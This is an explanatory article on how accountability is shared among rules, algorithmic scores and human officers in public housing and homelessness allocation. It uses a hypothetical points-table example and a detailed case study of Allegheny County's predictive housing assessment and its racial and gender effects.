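# Human officers' accountability when algorithmic rankings inform public housing and benefit decisions

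## How rules, rankings and officers share an allocation decision

Public housing agencies, welfare offices and homelessness services often have more eligible applicants than homes, payments or places, so they need a procedure to decide who gets help now and who waits. Many combine conditions set in law or policy with a score from a questionnaire, a points table or a statistical model. The case then goes to an officer, the public official or contracted worker who makes, signs or prepares the decision. When a family misses out on a home it should have had, the fault may lie in the rules, the score or the officer's decision, but the family usually sees only the officer's name.

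The American Housing Choice Voucher is a typical scheme. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 8 Tenant-Based Assistance*, the federal housing department pays rent subsidies and state or local public housing agencies run the programme. Households that received a voucher in 2017 had waited 27 months on average, according to *Allocation of the Limited Subsidies for Affordable Housing*. Some places ration vouchers by waiting list and others by lottery, and some add preferences or extra screening to either method.

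### The steps of an allocation

An allocation usually starts with eligibility rules, the conditions a person must meet before the agency considers their case. Examples are an income ceiling and a minimum period of residence. A person who fails any of these rules doesn't get a place in the queue, however great their need.

The agency then gives each remaining household a score. In a points system, staff add up published points for listed circumstances, without making any prediction. Under the Boston Housing Authority's *Priorities and Preferences*, for example, a homeless applicant gets 30 priority points, a standard applicant gets none, and a veteran can add three preference points. A predictive model instead uses past records to estimate how likely an event is for a given person. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) describes one from Santa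 Clara County, California, the Silicon Valley Triage Tool, which uses data from seven county agencies to predict which homeless people will become heavy users of costly public services in the next year.

Scores and a tie-breaking rule determine the ranking, which is the order in which the agency takes cases. An officer then matches a household to a vacancy and approves or refuses. How much the officer can change depends on her discretion, which here means her lawful freedom to choose between outcomes in an individual case. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, finds that the word has many facets across law and other disciplines. An officer overrides the system when she departs from the score, ranking or classification it produced. An applicant who thinks the result is wrong may then appeal.

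Real schemes are less orderly than this. The Code of Federal Regulations reserves at least 75 per cent of a year's voucher admissions for families on extremely low incomes, so an agency that is behind on this quota may have to pass over a household with more points. In Los Angeles, a new building may accept only veterans over 55, which adds an eligibility rule after scoring, and case managers can press for a client whose score looks too low, according to The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023).

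Rules also govern how applicants are matched to homes. Naik and Thakral (2026) compare a British method, in which applicants sign up for any homes in a batch that they find acceptable, with an American one, in which the agency makes one offer after another and penalises refusals. If applicants choose rationally, fewer of them hold out for a better home under the American method, but it follows the order of priority less closely.

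### Five households and two homes

A hypothetical town has two vacant flats and five applicants. The council considers only households that have lived in the town for at least two years. Its points table gives 40 points for living in a shelter, 25 for a medical condition that the current home makes worse, 15 for overcrowding, and 1 for each full year on the waiting list.

| Household | Circumstances on file | Score | Rank |
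|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shelter, 3 years' wait | 43 | 1 |
| B | Medical condition, overcrowding, 2 years' wait | 42 | 2 |
| C | Medical condition, 4 years' wait | 29 | 3 |
| D | Overcrowding, 6 years' wait | 21 | 4 |
| E | Shelter, medical condition, 1 year's wait, 14 months in town | None (ineligible) | None |

The two flats would go to A and B under the ranking. The officer approves A but overrides the ranking for the second flat, choosing C instead of B, because C's caseworker has reported threats from a violent former partner and the table has no points for danger.

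Nobody in the office knows two further facts. Household E moved to the town 26 months ago, but a clerk typed the wrong year. Household D includes a man whose lung disease gets worse in their damp flat, but he never sent in the doctor's letter that would have added 25 points. With both records corrected, the order becomes E with 66, D with 46, A with 43, B with 42 and C with 29. Under the council's own rules, the two flats should have gone to E and D, but the officer had no reason to look at either household.

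The clerk's mistake came at the eligibility stage and excluded E before anyone counted points. If E really had arrived 14 months ago, the clerk would have been right, and any complaint would be about the two-year rule itself. D's missing letter mattered at the scoring stage. Giving no points for violence is a design error if one thinks danger should count, and it affects every applicant in C's position. The same goes for the weight on waiting time, without which A and B would tie at 40.

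After all this, the officer can also make mistakes, either by overriding the ranking or by following it. If C's caseworker was wrong about the threats, the override took a flat from B without good reason. If the officer had instead visited D, seen an oxygen cylinder by the bed and still let the 21 points stand, she would have been wrong to follow the ranking. She might have done so through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

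An appeal can repair these errors only if the applicant knows what to contest. B might find out that a lower-ranked household got the flat, but E would need to know which date the clerk entered, and D would need to know that a letter was worth 25 points. A reviewer who opens the file will see one obvious departure from the ranking, C over B, with the officer's name beside it, while the mistakes that deprived D and E of homes will look like ordinary data.

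### Why officers have discretion, and how software moves it

The case for letting an officer depart from a ranking draws on the classic account of discretion, *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. It concerns public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits and sanctions. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) build on it in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. Legislators write general rules, but cases turn out to be more varied than they foresaw, so somebody has to decide whether an applicant is employable or whether a student's parents count as unwilling to pay. Lipsky also made the stronger claim that these employees' decisions and routines, including the devices they invent to cope with uncertainty and work pressure, effectively become public policy.

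That freedom can help or hurt an applicant. Officials in the old Dutch student grants department knew many of their applicants and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. But they also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

Some experimental evidence suggests that human judgement can do better than an automated substitute. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) worked with Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where some analysts received case lists from managers and others from an algorithm. Replacing the managers with the algorithm cut timely completion by 5 percentage points. However, the experiment concerned how work was divided among staff, and its result is about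 speed rather than fairness to applicants.

Governments had long limited this discretion through detailed law, a superior's signature, objection procedures and courts. Bovens and Zouridis describe how computers then removed most of what was left in the grants department. The first machines, in the mid-1960s, stored information and printed decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so the organisation kept turning judgements into categories. By the early 1980s officers were still formally responsible for assessing each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law set out the assessment in elaborate detail, and form processors replaced the officers. From then on, a person assessed an application only if the student lodged an objection.

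The two scholars call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. In the next stage, a system-level bureaucracy, staff handle individual cases only through help desks and objections. System designers, legal policy staff and IT experts now have the discretion to decide how to define a vague term or which agencies' records to link, and each decision settles thousands of cases. Their decisions can be legally wrong. For example, designers turned the Dutch rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, and the administrative court rejected their interpretation.

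Automation also makes decisions more rigid. Under the older Dutch traffic law, a prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed convincingly that a road sign was missing, but the automated scheme allowed no one to do so. Bovens and Zouridis therefore want hardship clauses that let citizens raise circumstances the algorithm leaves out, along with public access to the decision trees and outside supervision of the designers. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, sees a similar shift in American federal agencies, which increasingly require officials to evaluate claims through digital systems.

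Bovens and Zouridis limit their argument to large agencies that process routine cases under if-then rules, and their evidence is two Dutch examples. Housing allocation differs because somebody still has to match a family to a flat, so it mostly stays at the screen level, where the officer and the computer share the case. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system supported them fully. Most errors arose where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggest in a footnote that the screen-level bureaucracy may be only the third-best of the three options.

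Decisions can also move away from front-line officers without any software. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Waiting list* section gives American voucher agencies the freedom to set local preferences for who comes first, provided that they base them on local housing needs and consider public comment. Their admission policy must state the system they use, under the same code's *How applicants are selected*. These policies go into an administrative plan, which can be long. In the plan of HOC, the housing agency of Montgomery County, Maryland, the chapter *Establishing Preferences and Maintaining the Waitlist* (2024) alone takes 23 pages.

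The Congressional Research Service's *The Use of Discretionary Authority in the Housing Choice Voucher Program* (2012) found that many agencies seem to have bought their plans from private companies. Some appeared to think that their authority was limited to the options in the purchased plan. An officer in such an agency works within choices that a vendor drafted and that her managers may not know they can change.

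### What a score replaces

The American social scientists Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang argue in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022) that algorithms in social policy should usually be compared with categorical prioritization, the method they would replace. Much of the debate about algorithms in government instead compares them with officials deciding freely. In categorical prioritization, officials choose by hand which attributes earn priority, divide continuous measures such as income into categories, and choose the rules that turn categories into levels of priority. The council's points table in the example works this way.

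Johnson and Zhang (2019) report in *Manual Categories Versus Machine Learning in U.S. Social Policy* that housing authorities allocating vouchers tend to rank veterans above households that spend more than 30 per cent of their income on rent, although helping the second group is arguably closer to the purpose of housing assistance. Anyone can read in the policy that veterans come first, but the reason is much harder to find, which they call a transparency paradox. Political power may be part of the reason. Johnson told Georgetown's McCourt School that homelessness often ranks below age and disability in voucher points systems, which suggests that advocates for elderly or disabled people have more political influence.

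Categories also require applicants to prove that they belong. When a category is worth a great deal, policymakers add checks to keep out people who do not belong in it, and these checks also keep out people who do belong but lack the time or know-how to prove it. Household D's missing letter is an error of this sort. Johnson and Zhang demonstrate the effect with data on how parents get a child's disability certified at school, so it is plausible for housing but not shown by their data.

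They think predictive models might do better on both counts. Designers would have to name an outcome, such as the risk of homelessness, and the model would derive the weights from past cases. A stigmatised group at high risk, such as people with substance dependence, could then move up the list. The model might also use records that agencies already hold, so that applicants would have to prove less themselves.

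Johnson and Zhang argue persuasively that an officer who works from a points table never had a free hand for a model to take away. Their hopes for prediction are less secure, since somebody still has to choose which outcome to predict. The Silicon Valley Triage Tool predicts cost, and Levy and colleagues explain that this could rank young people too low if they cost little now but will suffer for longer. Women, immigrants and minorities could also rank too low if they cost less for reasons unrelated to need. A points table can at least recognise several kinds of claim at once, which Johnson herself counts in its favour.

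Offices also differ in how they made allocation decisions before adopting an algorithm. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, compare algorithms with professional judgement, requests from would-be beneficiaries, manual rules and points, and lotteries. Introducing a model reduces officers' discretion in an office that relied on caseworkers' judgement, but not in one that used a lottery, where officers had no discretion to lose.

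### Who answers, to whom and for what

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. This is narrower than the word's frequent use as a loose term for good government, and it can be checked against a real case. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be informal, and they need only be possible. An ombudsman who cannot impose a penalty still counts as a forum if a critical report leads parliament to put pressure on the minister.

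Publishing a points table makes a council transparent, but under this definition nobody is accountable for the table until a forum can question the people who made it and judge their answers. Public comment on a voucher agency's preferences does not count as accountability either, because it comes before the policy takes effect and Bovens treats accountability as retrospective.

A public official may face several forums at once: elected politicians, courts, auditors and ombudsmen, professional bodies, and client or interest groups. These forums apply different standards, so an officer can satisfy one and fail another. A court reviewing the override in favour of C would ask whether the law allowed it, and perhaps who had legally made the decision. An auditor might look for reasons on the file, and a professional body might ask what a competent housing officer would have done about the threats.

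The forums face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that an outsider struggles to find out who did what. In the invented town, councillors passed the residence rule, someone drew up the points table, a clerk typed the date, a caseworker reported the threats and an officer signed. Some of them may have left before anyone noticed a mistake.

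Bovens describes four ways around this. A forum can treat the whole organisation as one actor, which courts and administrative forums often do to avoid searching for individuals. It can call the person at the top to account and leave her to deal with her subordinates. It can hold any member liable for the whole, which Bovens thinks is fair only in special circumstances, such as a small cabinet. Or it can judge each official by his or her own contribution. He finds this last way the most morally adequate, but it is also the most demanding because the forum needs to know what each person did. For household E, action against the council as a body would be enough to win a flat, but it would not show who typed the wrong year or whether the same mistake had shut out anyone else.

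Judging individuals goes badly wrong when a forum blames the person closest to the harm and overlooks how little that person controlled. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The nearest human operator can take the moral and legal blame for an automated system's failure, while the technology's reputation survives.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and workers had orders to test valves in a way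 that cut corners. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error.

Elish objects that the blame stopped with the operators, though she does not deny that they made mistakes. Her cases involve reactors, aircraft and self-driving cars. An important difference is that a housing officer, unlike a control-room operator, normally has time to phone someone before acting. The comparison holds best where the officer sees a score without its inputs or has no authority to change the score.

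Organisations can also blame an algorithm for decisions that people made. When Stanford's medical centre put senior administrators ahead of frontline staff for Covid-19 vaccines, its personnel blamed a "very complex algorithm". Levy and colleagues point out that the algorithm had carried out exactly the rules that decision-makers chose. The invented council could try the same excuse with E, or it could point to the officer's signature, but neither would be a fair account. The officer knew why she put C ahead of B and could have done otherwise, so she ought to justify that choice to B. She did not know about the wrong date or the missing letter, so the people who ran the intake and decided what an officer gets to see should answer for those.

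## Allegheny County: a risk score ranks the housing waiting list

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which contains Pittsburgh, uses a predictive model to rank homeless people for housing. Its published documents show how a case moves from the first phone call to the offer of a home. The county's Department of Human Services runs coordinated entry, the American arrangement in which one local system assesses homeless people and refers them to housing programmes. People apply through the Allegheny Link office. The two main programmes are permanent supportive housing, which combines a home with services for disabled people and has no time limit, and rapid rehousing, which helps people find a home and pay the rent for a while.

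The county has far too little of either. In 2019 the Link assessed more than 2,000 eligible households, while about 800 units became available, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). The number of beds in permanent supportive housing fell from 1,810 in January 2020 to 1,167 in January 2025.

Until 2020 the Link's staff ranked people with the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that could take 45 minutes and asked about drugs, sex and self-harm. On 28 August 2020 the department replaced it with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which researchers at Auckland University of Technology had built from county records. The department's analysts rebuilt the tool in 2025 and described their methods in *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2026).

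### From county records to a score

An intake worker checks that the caller is homeless and then runs the tool, which pulls the person's records from the county's data warehouse. The analysts considered 796 features of these records, of which 316 concern mental health and addiction and 246 concern criminal charges and jail. The rest cover shelter stays, physical health, child welfare cases, benefits and demographics.

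Four component models use some of these features to estimate how likely four events are in the next 12 months if the person stays without housing. The events are a mental health inpatient stay, four or more emergency room visits, a jail booking, and continued homelessness, which the analysts measure by shelter use or contact with a street outreach team.

The department's documents leave it unclear whether the tool uses race. The department states in its FAQs that the tool uses age and gender but not race. Yet its methodology report from the same month lists race and ethnicity among 30 demographic features that the analysts considered, and the homelessness model kept 29 of them. If that list is right, the model uses race, ethnicity or both. An officer who had to explain a score to an applicant would not know which document to rely on.

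The training data are 18,008 assessments from January 2016 to June 2024. The two health models use only the 13,673 that concern people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, because the county cannot see other people's hospital care. The analysts also trained the models only on people who had not later got housing through the two programmes, because housing may prevent the harms the models predict. If a woman with a long psychiatric history got a flat and then stayed out of hospital, a model trained on her case might score such a history as low risk.

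Leaving out people who got housing skews the sample. Since 2020 the county has used the score to decide who gets housing, so the people who remain are on the whole less at risk than the people it is most important to identify. The analysts therefore gave more weight to unhoused people who closely resembled those who got housing. In the standard form of this method, an unhoused person who had a probability *p* of getting housing counts 1/(1 − *p*) times. If 80 out of 100 similar people got housing, the model is trained only on the other 20, so each of them counts five times to represent all 100. If only 10 out of 100 got housing, each of the other 90 counts about 1.1 times.

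To estimate *p*, the analysts used the year, the person's scores, chronic homelessness, membership of a priority group and the caseworker's identity. Including the caseworker allowed for some caseworkers' clients getting housing more often than others', though the analysts do not report how much difference this made. The correction fails if something outside these records determined who got a home. For example, if caseworkers pushed hardest for people whose danger did not appear in the data, those who were not housed would be safer than their records suggest, and the model would underestimate the risk to people with similar records.

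The next step turns four predictions into one number. Each component model places a person on a scale from 1 to 20, where 20 is the riskiest twentieth. The Auckland team's *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (Centre for Social Data Analytics, 2020) lists the points for each band: a 20 earns 5 points, 18 or 19 earns 4, 15 to 17 earns 3, 10 to 14 earns 2, and 5 to 9 earns 1. In the 2025 version, the homelessness prediction earns 15 points in the top band and 3 in the lowest band that earns any. The department publishes only those two values, so the 9 points in the example below are based on the assumption that it also tripled the points for the middle bands.

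| Predicted event | Invented client's place, 1–20 | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health inpatient stay | 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Four or more emergency room visits | 12 | 2 of 5 |
| Jail booking | 18 | 4 of 5 |
| Homelessness | 16 | 9 of 15 |
| Total | | 16 of 30 |

Finally, the tool sorts totals into ten equal-sized groups, numbered 1 to 10. If this client's 16 points exceed the totals of 85 per cent of the comparison group, he gets a 9. He could not work out this score from his own circumstances, as a household can with an ordinary points table, because the points come from predictions and the final score depends on other people's totals.

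The weights strongly affect the ranking. A woman in the riskiest twentieth for hospital, emergency room and jail, but with a place below 5 for homelessness, would get 15 points and rank behind the man in the table. That order is defensible, but it results from the analysts' decision to make homelessness half the score, and no officer who handles her case has any say in that decision.

### What a score of 10 predicts

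The department reports accuracy mainly as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who later experiences the event had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

| Event within 12 months | AUC of the final score | Rate among all clients | Rate among clients scoring 10 | Share of all cases found among the 10s |
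|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health inpatient stay | 0.71 | 12% | 29% | 26% |
| Four or more emergency room visits | 0.66 | 24% | 46% | 21% |
| Jail booking | 0.72 | 16% | 39% | 22% |
| Homelessness | 0.68 | 32% | 58% | 16% |

People who score 10 are therefore about twice as likely as the average client to suffer each harm. This makes the score useful for ranking many people, and the old questionnaire did worse on every outcome, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59. The score is much less reliable for predicting what will happen to one person, so an intake worker who doubts it may well be right. Of every 100 people who score 10, 61 will not go to jail within the year, and 84 per cent of the people who remain or become homeless again score 9 or lower.

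Before 2025 the score was barely better than chance at predicting homelessness, with an AUC of 0.54. The Auckland team had deliberately left homelessness out because, as the Centre for Social Data Analytics explained, the county's records show contact with shelters and outreach teams rather than homelessness itself. About 85 per cent of the people who got no housing did not reappear in those records within a year, and nobody could tell how many had found a home. When the team checked its trial models against deaths, people rated high risk by the hospital and jail models died more often than others, but those rated high risk by the homelessness models did not. The team concluded that people who kept turning up at shelters were probably not the worst off.

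The 2025 analysts took the opposite view because they had evidence that the two housing programmes nearly eliminate future homelessness, so a person likely to stay homeless has much to gain from a place. The earlier objection about the records still applies. The new version does about as well as the old one on deaths, at least. Among people scoring 8 to 10, 4.4 per cent died, compared with 4.5 per cent under the old version.

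### How the score meets the rules

A high score does not make anyone eligible. Permanent supportive housing requires a disabling condition, families go into family units, and some units are only for veterans, people aged 18 to 24 or people fleeing domestic violence. For 2019–20 the Auckland team expected 144 places in the shorter family programmes, with 71 of them reserved for people at risk of domestic violence. The score does not predict domestic violence, so the county reserves these places and asks about the risk at intake.

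Chronic homelessness also counts separately from the score. It means having a disability and having been homeless for 12 months, either in a row or in total over at least four episodes in three years. When two people have the same score, chronic homelessness and veteran status break the tie, according to *DHS's Response to Eticas' Report* (2020), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' reply to the firm that reviewed the tool before its launch.

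Under the 2020 scheme, the county used these facts and the score to place each person in one of four priority groups for each type of housing. For single people's supportive housing, for example, the top group included those who scored in the top tenth, had a history of chronic homelessness, and were veterans, young adults or fleeing violence. When a unit became available, the county found the highest group with an eligible member and called the eligible person in that group who had waited longest. A veteran in the second group could therefore get a veterans' unit before a non-veteran in the first.

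The 2026 FAQs describe a simpler rule, under which the vacancy goes to the person with the highest score. This can change who gets the home. Suppose two veterans are in the same group, one with a 9 who has waited since January and one with a 10 who called last week. The first would get the home under the 2020 scheme, and the second would get it under the FAQs. Under either rule, people without children need a high score. The analysts write that single people are most likely to get housing with a 10, while families have a good chance from 7 upwards. About 500 households were on a waiting list in any month, according to the department's *Report on Client Focus Groups* (2020).

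None of this establishes that housing helps the highest scorers most. The score estimates what will happen to people without a home, and a person at lower risk might benefit more from getting one. Lee, Sundberg and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization*, propose a way to test this. One of them, Pim Welle, works for the county and helped to rebuild the tool. A simple comparison of housed and unhoused people could mislead, for example if more people apply when times are bad and fewer of them get a place. Under the proposal, the county would assign people to priority queues partly at random, giving those at higher risk better odds of joining the top queue. It would then serve the queues in order, and people within each queue in order of arrival. Comparing later outcomes for similar people in different queues would show the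 effect of housing.

In such an experiment, two people with the same score could wait for very different lengths of time because of a random draw. An officer would have to explain the difference, and could justify it only if the department had told applicants about the draw beforehand.

### What the officers can change

The intake worker prepares the decision. A second officer, the homeless resource coordinator, decides whom to refer to a vacancy, and a housing provider then enrols the person.

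The intake worker's main power is to use an alternative questionnaire, which relies on clients' own accounts and also produces a score from 1 to 10. According to Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, workers must use it if the person's identity number in the data warehouse is less than 90 days old, or if the person moved to the county within the last 90 days, has not lived there consistently, or is fleeing domestic violence and so may have been unable to use services. Workers can also choose to use it in other cases, such as when the first score does not fit what the client has told them. They must record a reason each time, which a later reviewer can check.

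The higher of the two scores then counts. A worker can therefore use the questionnaire to raise a client's place but never to lower it, and the new score comes from the client's answers, not the worker's opinion. Among people who had both scores, Cheng and colleagues found no correlation between them (−0.02). This is not very surprising, since many of these people had thin records, but it means the questionnaire gave clients a nearly independent second chance at a higher score.

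The Auckland team designed the questionnaire to predict hospital stays, emergency visits and jail. Homelessness had no part in its design but now makes up half of the new model's score. The department still calls the two scores comparable, although the questionnaire's AUC for homelessness is only 0.55. A worker who uses the questionnaire because the records are thin therefore gets a score that is little better than chance at predicting the outcome with the most weight in the new model.

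If neither score seems right, staff can discuss the case with colleagues, which the department calls case conferencing, and give the person priority. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes a "prioritization request" for such cases and reports that it is rare. The paper does not name the county studied, but the tool's details match Allegheny's.

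According to the department's FAQs, the tool only ranks people, and the coordinator is "ultimately responsible" for deciding whom to refer. Yet the same document describes her job as matching people from the top of the list with vacancies. Cheng and colleagues write that strict eligibility rules limit what staff can do to alter anyone's place, and that officials who decide on bail or screen reports of child maltreatment have considerably more discretion. They describe the process rather than measure it, but the statistical results are consistent with their account. A model of who got served, based on the score, race and the date of the tool's launch, explained very little (a pseudo-R² of 0.03, where 0 means no explanatory power). Adding demographics and eligibility facts such as chronic homelessness raised the figure to 0.28. The department's own model of who gets housing, which was used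 for the reweighting, reaches an AUC of 0.88 with only half a dozen facts. One of them is the caseworker's identity, so individual officers may still influence the outcome somewhat.

The coordinator is left with largely practical decisions. Castillo, Zamorano and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness*, reviewed the tool for the firm Eticas before its launch. They learned that staff work through the list in the order they can manage rather than its exact order. An officer tries to reach a client at least three times in a day and then turns to the next person, while the first stays on the list for a later vacancy. Cheng and colleagues add that clients who are not in a shelter or an outreach programme drop off the list if staff cannot reach them for an update every 45 days. For people without a reliable phone, these routines may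 matter as much as a point on the score.

So the county's claim about responsibility is accurate for the referral but misleading for the ranking behind it. It is fair to hold the coordinator accountable for failing to make a phone call, or for offering a veterans' unit to someone who never served. She did not choose the four harms, the weights or the eligibility rules, so she is not the right person to justify them to a forum.

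Front-line staff have also had little say over the design. Kuo and colleagues spoke with four county workers, five staff of outside services and 12 people who were or had been homeless. One service provider recalled yearly discussions about which questions to add to the old questionnaire, and both workers and providers said such discussions stopped once the county adopted the algorithm. Some participants suspected the chosen harms measured costs to hospitals and jails rather than the suffering of homeless people. Interviews with four county workers are weak evidence about the staff as a whole, but these workers see both the scores and the clients.

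### Who got housing after the change

Before the model replaced the questionnaire, the Auckland team simulated the switch. In the simulation, 239 of the 415 places for single people would have gone to someone else, and Black single people would have received 76 more places. The actual changes after the launch were less striking.

Cheng and colleagues examined 6,542 assessments of single Black and white adults between January 2018 and March 2022, about two thirds of them from before the tool's launch. They counted people as served if a housing provider enrolled them, though enrolment does not always lead to a home. They also ran the tool on the cases from before the launch and found that, after accounting for eligibility, earlier decisions had not followed the risks it measures. After the launch, each extra point on the score was associated with roughly 35 per cent higher odds of being served,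 so the tool did change who got help.

The racial gap in who received services remained after the launch. Providers served 14.5 per cent of Black clients and 17.6 per cent of white clients before the launch, and 19.5 and 23.3 per cent afterwards. Among people scoring 9 or 10, the gap appeared to close, but the change was not statistically significant in the regressions.

Most of the remaining difference comes from the alternative questionnaire. Staff gave it to 24.5 per cent of white clients and 11.8 per cent of Black clients, mainly because white clients' records contained less data. Of the 399 people who answered it, providers served 30.0 per cent of the white clients and 15.4 per cent of the Black clients. Among the other clients, providers served about 21 per cent of white clients and 20 per cent of Black clients. The simulation did not include the questionnaire's effect because it gave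 everyone a score from the model.

The study can't show that intake workers favoured white clients. Most of the recorded reasons for using the questionnaire were factual, such as a new record or a home outside the county. White clients were also more often chronically homeless or disabled, which makes them eligible for more programmes. When Cheng and colleagues controlled for such differences, the gap among the 399 was no longer statistically significant, though mostly because the estimate became less precise, not because it shrank much. The numbers are also small, since the 15.4 per cent amounts to about 21 Black clients and another 20 would have closed the gap.

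The pandemic further complicates the comparison over time. Pennsylvania's stay-at-home order came in March 2020 and ended in the county in September, a few weeks after the launch. The department had meanwhile changed its programmes to get more people off the streets, so nobody can say how much of the rise in service was due to the tool. One of the four researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, had led the tool's development, and another had interned at the department, which could comment on the paper but not block it. The researchers disclose all this, and their main result on race is unfavourable to the tool.

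Staff also used the questionnaire more often than the department had expected. They used it in 18 per cent of the post-launch assessments in the study, while the FAQs still give the share of people with too little data as about 5 per cent. The two figures cover different groups, since workers may use the questionnaire for other reasons and the study left out families. Even so, the choice of form, whether an officer makes it or a rule determines it, affects many more cases than the published estimate suggests.

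### The Eticas review and what followed

Castillo and colleagues tested the first version for discrimination before anyone used it on real applicants. Their most informative measure was the share of people who later suffered a harm whom the model had missed, meaning it had not rated them as high risk. Among singles, the model missed 54 per cent of the women who later had a mental health inpatient stay and 41 per cent of the men. For frequent emergency visits, it missed 57 per cent of women and 41 per cent of men. It missed white clients somewhat more often than Black clients on these two health outcomes, but for jail it missed 62 per cent of Black clients and 52 per cent of white clients. It also missed single veterans more often than single non-veterans on hospital stays and jail.

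The reviewers nevertheless found no large discrimination and described the difference between men and women as small, although a gap of 13 to 16 percentage points seems too large for that description. They advised the county to monitor how women fared, handle veterans through a separate rule, rebuild the model at least once a year and explain it to clients in plain language.

The department accepted nearly all of this. It pointed to the tie-break and the units reserved for veterans, and conceded that single women were still at a slight disadvantage after its rules were applied. It promised to run monthly checks on protected groups, rebuild the tool every year and commission an outside evaluation. It planned to invite bids for the evaluation in 2021.

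The county updated the model in November 2020 and did not update it again until August 2025, so for almost five years the tool relied on training data that ended in September 2019. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current page on the tool, *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services*, lists the Eticas review among its publications but no outside evaluation of the tool in use. The department shares data with researchers, and the work of Cheng and colleagues partly makes up for the lack of such an evaluation. On another public page, *Allegheny Housing Assessment*, the county describes three predicted harms instead of four and promises to invite bids for an independent evaluation in early 2021.

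The department calculates that the new version reduces women's share of singles scoring 10 from 30 to 23 per cent, and their share of families scoring 7 or more from 83 to 71 per cent. Its analysts attribute this to the new homelessness component, since 38 per cent of men but only 26 per cent of women are homeless again within a year. That is a good reason if homeless women turn to shelters and outreach teams as readily as homeless men do. If they do so less often, the records understate their risk. The analysts conclude that the update does not substantially shift the allocation of resources, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures. Changing the score in this way is the kind of decision that Bovens and Zouridis ascribe to system designers. It will affect many women's chances of getting a home, but it will not appear in their individual files.

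The department has put more effort into technical monitoring. Its staff compare each day's scores with the historical pattern, and since 2025 the system has held back scores that look unusual until a person has checked them. Staff also compare scores with what happens to people soon afterwards. For example, 19.0 per cent of the people who scored 10 in spring 2025 used a shelter or met an outreach team within two weeks, compared with 8.3 per cent of all clients.

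Checks like these will catch a broken data feed or a sudden jump in everyone's scores, but they are unlikely to catch a single wrong entry, like the mistyped year that lost household E a flat in the invented town, because one mistake barely changes the overall pattern. The client is better placed to notice it, and the online service AccessMyInfo lets clients see the personal details and service history that the county holds on them. Clients cannot opt out of the score where enough data exist, though a new contact with the Link can lead to a new score. The FAQs mention no appeal. In focus groups, clients asked to know more about their position on the waiting list, and in January 2026 the department was still considering how to tell them.

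## Caseworkers and vulnerability scores in other American homelessness services

Allegheny County now scores homeless people from government records. Elsewhere in the United States, the score typically comes from what people say about themselves, so the caseworker who asks the questions has more influence over it. According to *CESTTRR Final Report 2023* (2023), the federal housing department has required since 2012 that communities receiving its money standardise their assessments and put the most vulnerable people first. Until recently, the most widely used tool for this was the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), the questionnaire that Allegheny abandoned. It came from the consultancy OrgCode and the nonprofit Community Solutions.

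### The VI-SPDAT and its cut-offs

The adult version in Los Angeles had 35 questions about housing history, risks, daily functioning and health (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025, *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*). The answers produce a score from 0 to 17. OrgCode also recommended cut-offs (Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2023, *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*). People who score 8 or more get priority for permanent supportive housing, those who score 4 to 7 are directed to rapid rehousing, and those below 4 get services but no housing.

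One extra point on a vulnerability score can, in principle, move someone from a short-term rent subsidy to a permanent home with support. But Los Angeles had more than 75,000 homeless people in 2024 and 22,266 permanent homes for them, most of which already had tenants.

Tang and colleagues object that OrgCode did not base the points or the cut-offs on evidence about how people fare in each kind of housing. The cut-offs also don't depend on how many homes become available, so a community can tell far more people that they qualify than it can house. Another weakness is that counting yes-or-no answers doesn't measure how severe each problem is. If each yes is worth a point, a man with nine fairly mild problems scores 9 and qualifies for supportive housing, while a woman whose severe psychosis accounts for most of her troubles may score 3 and qualify only for services.

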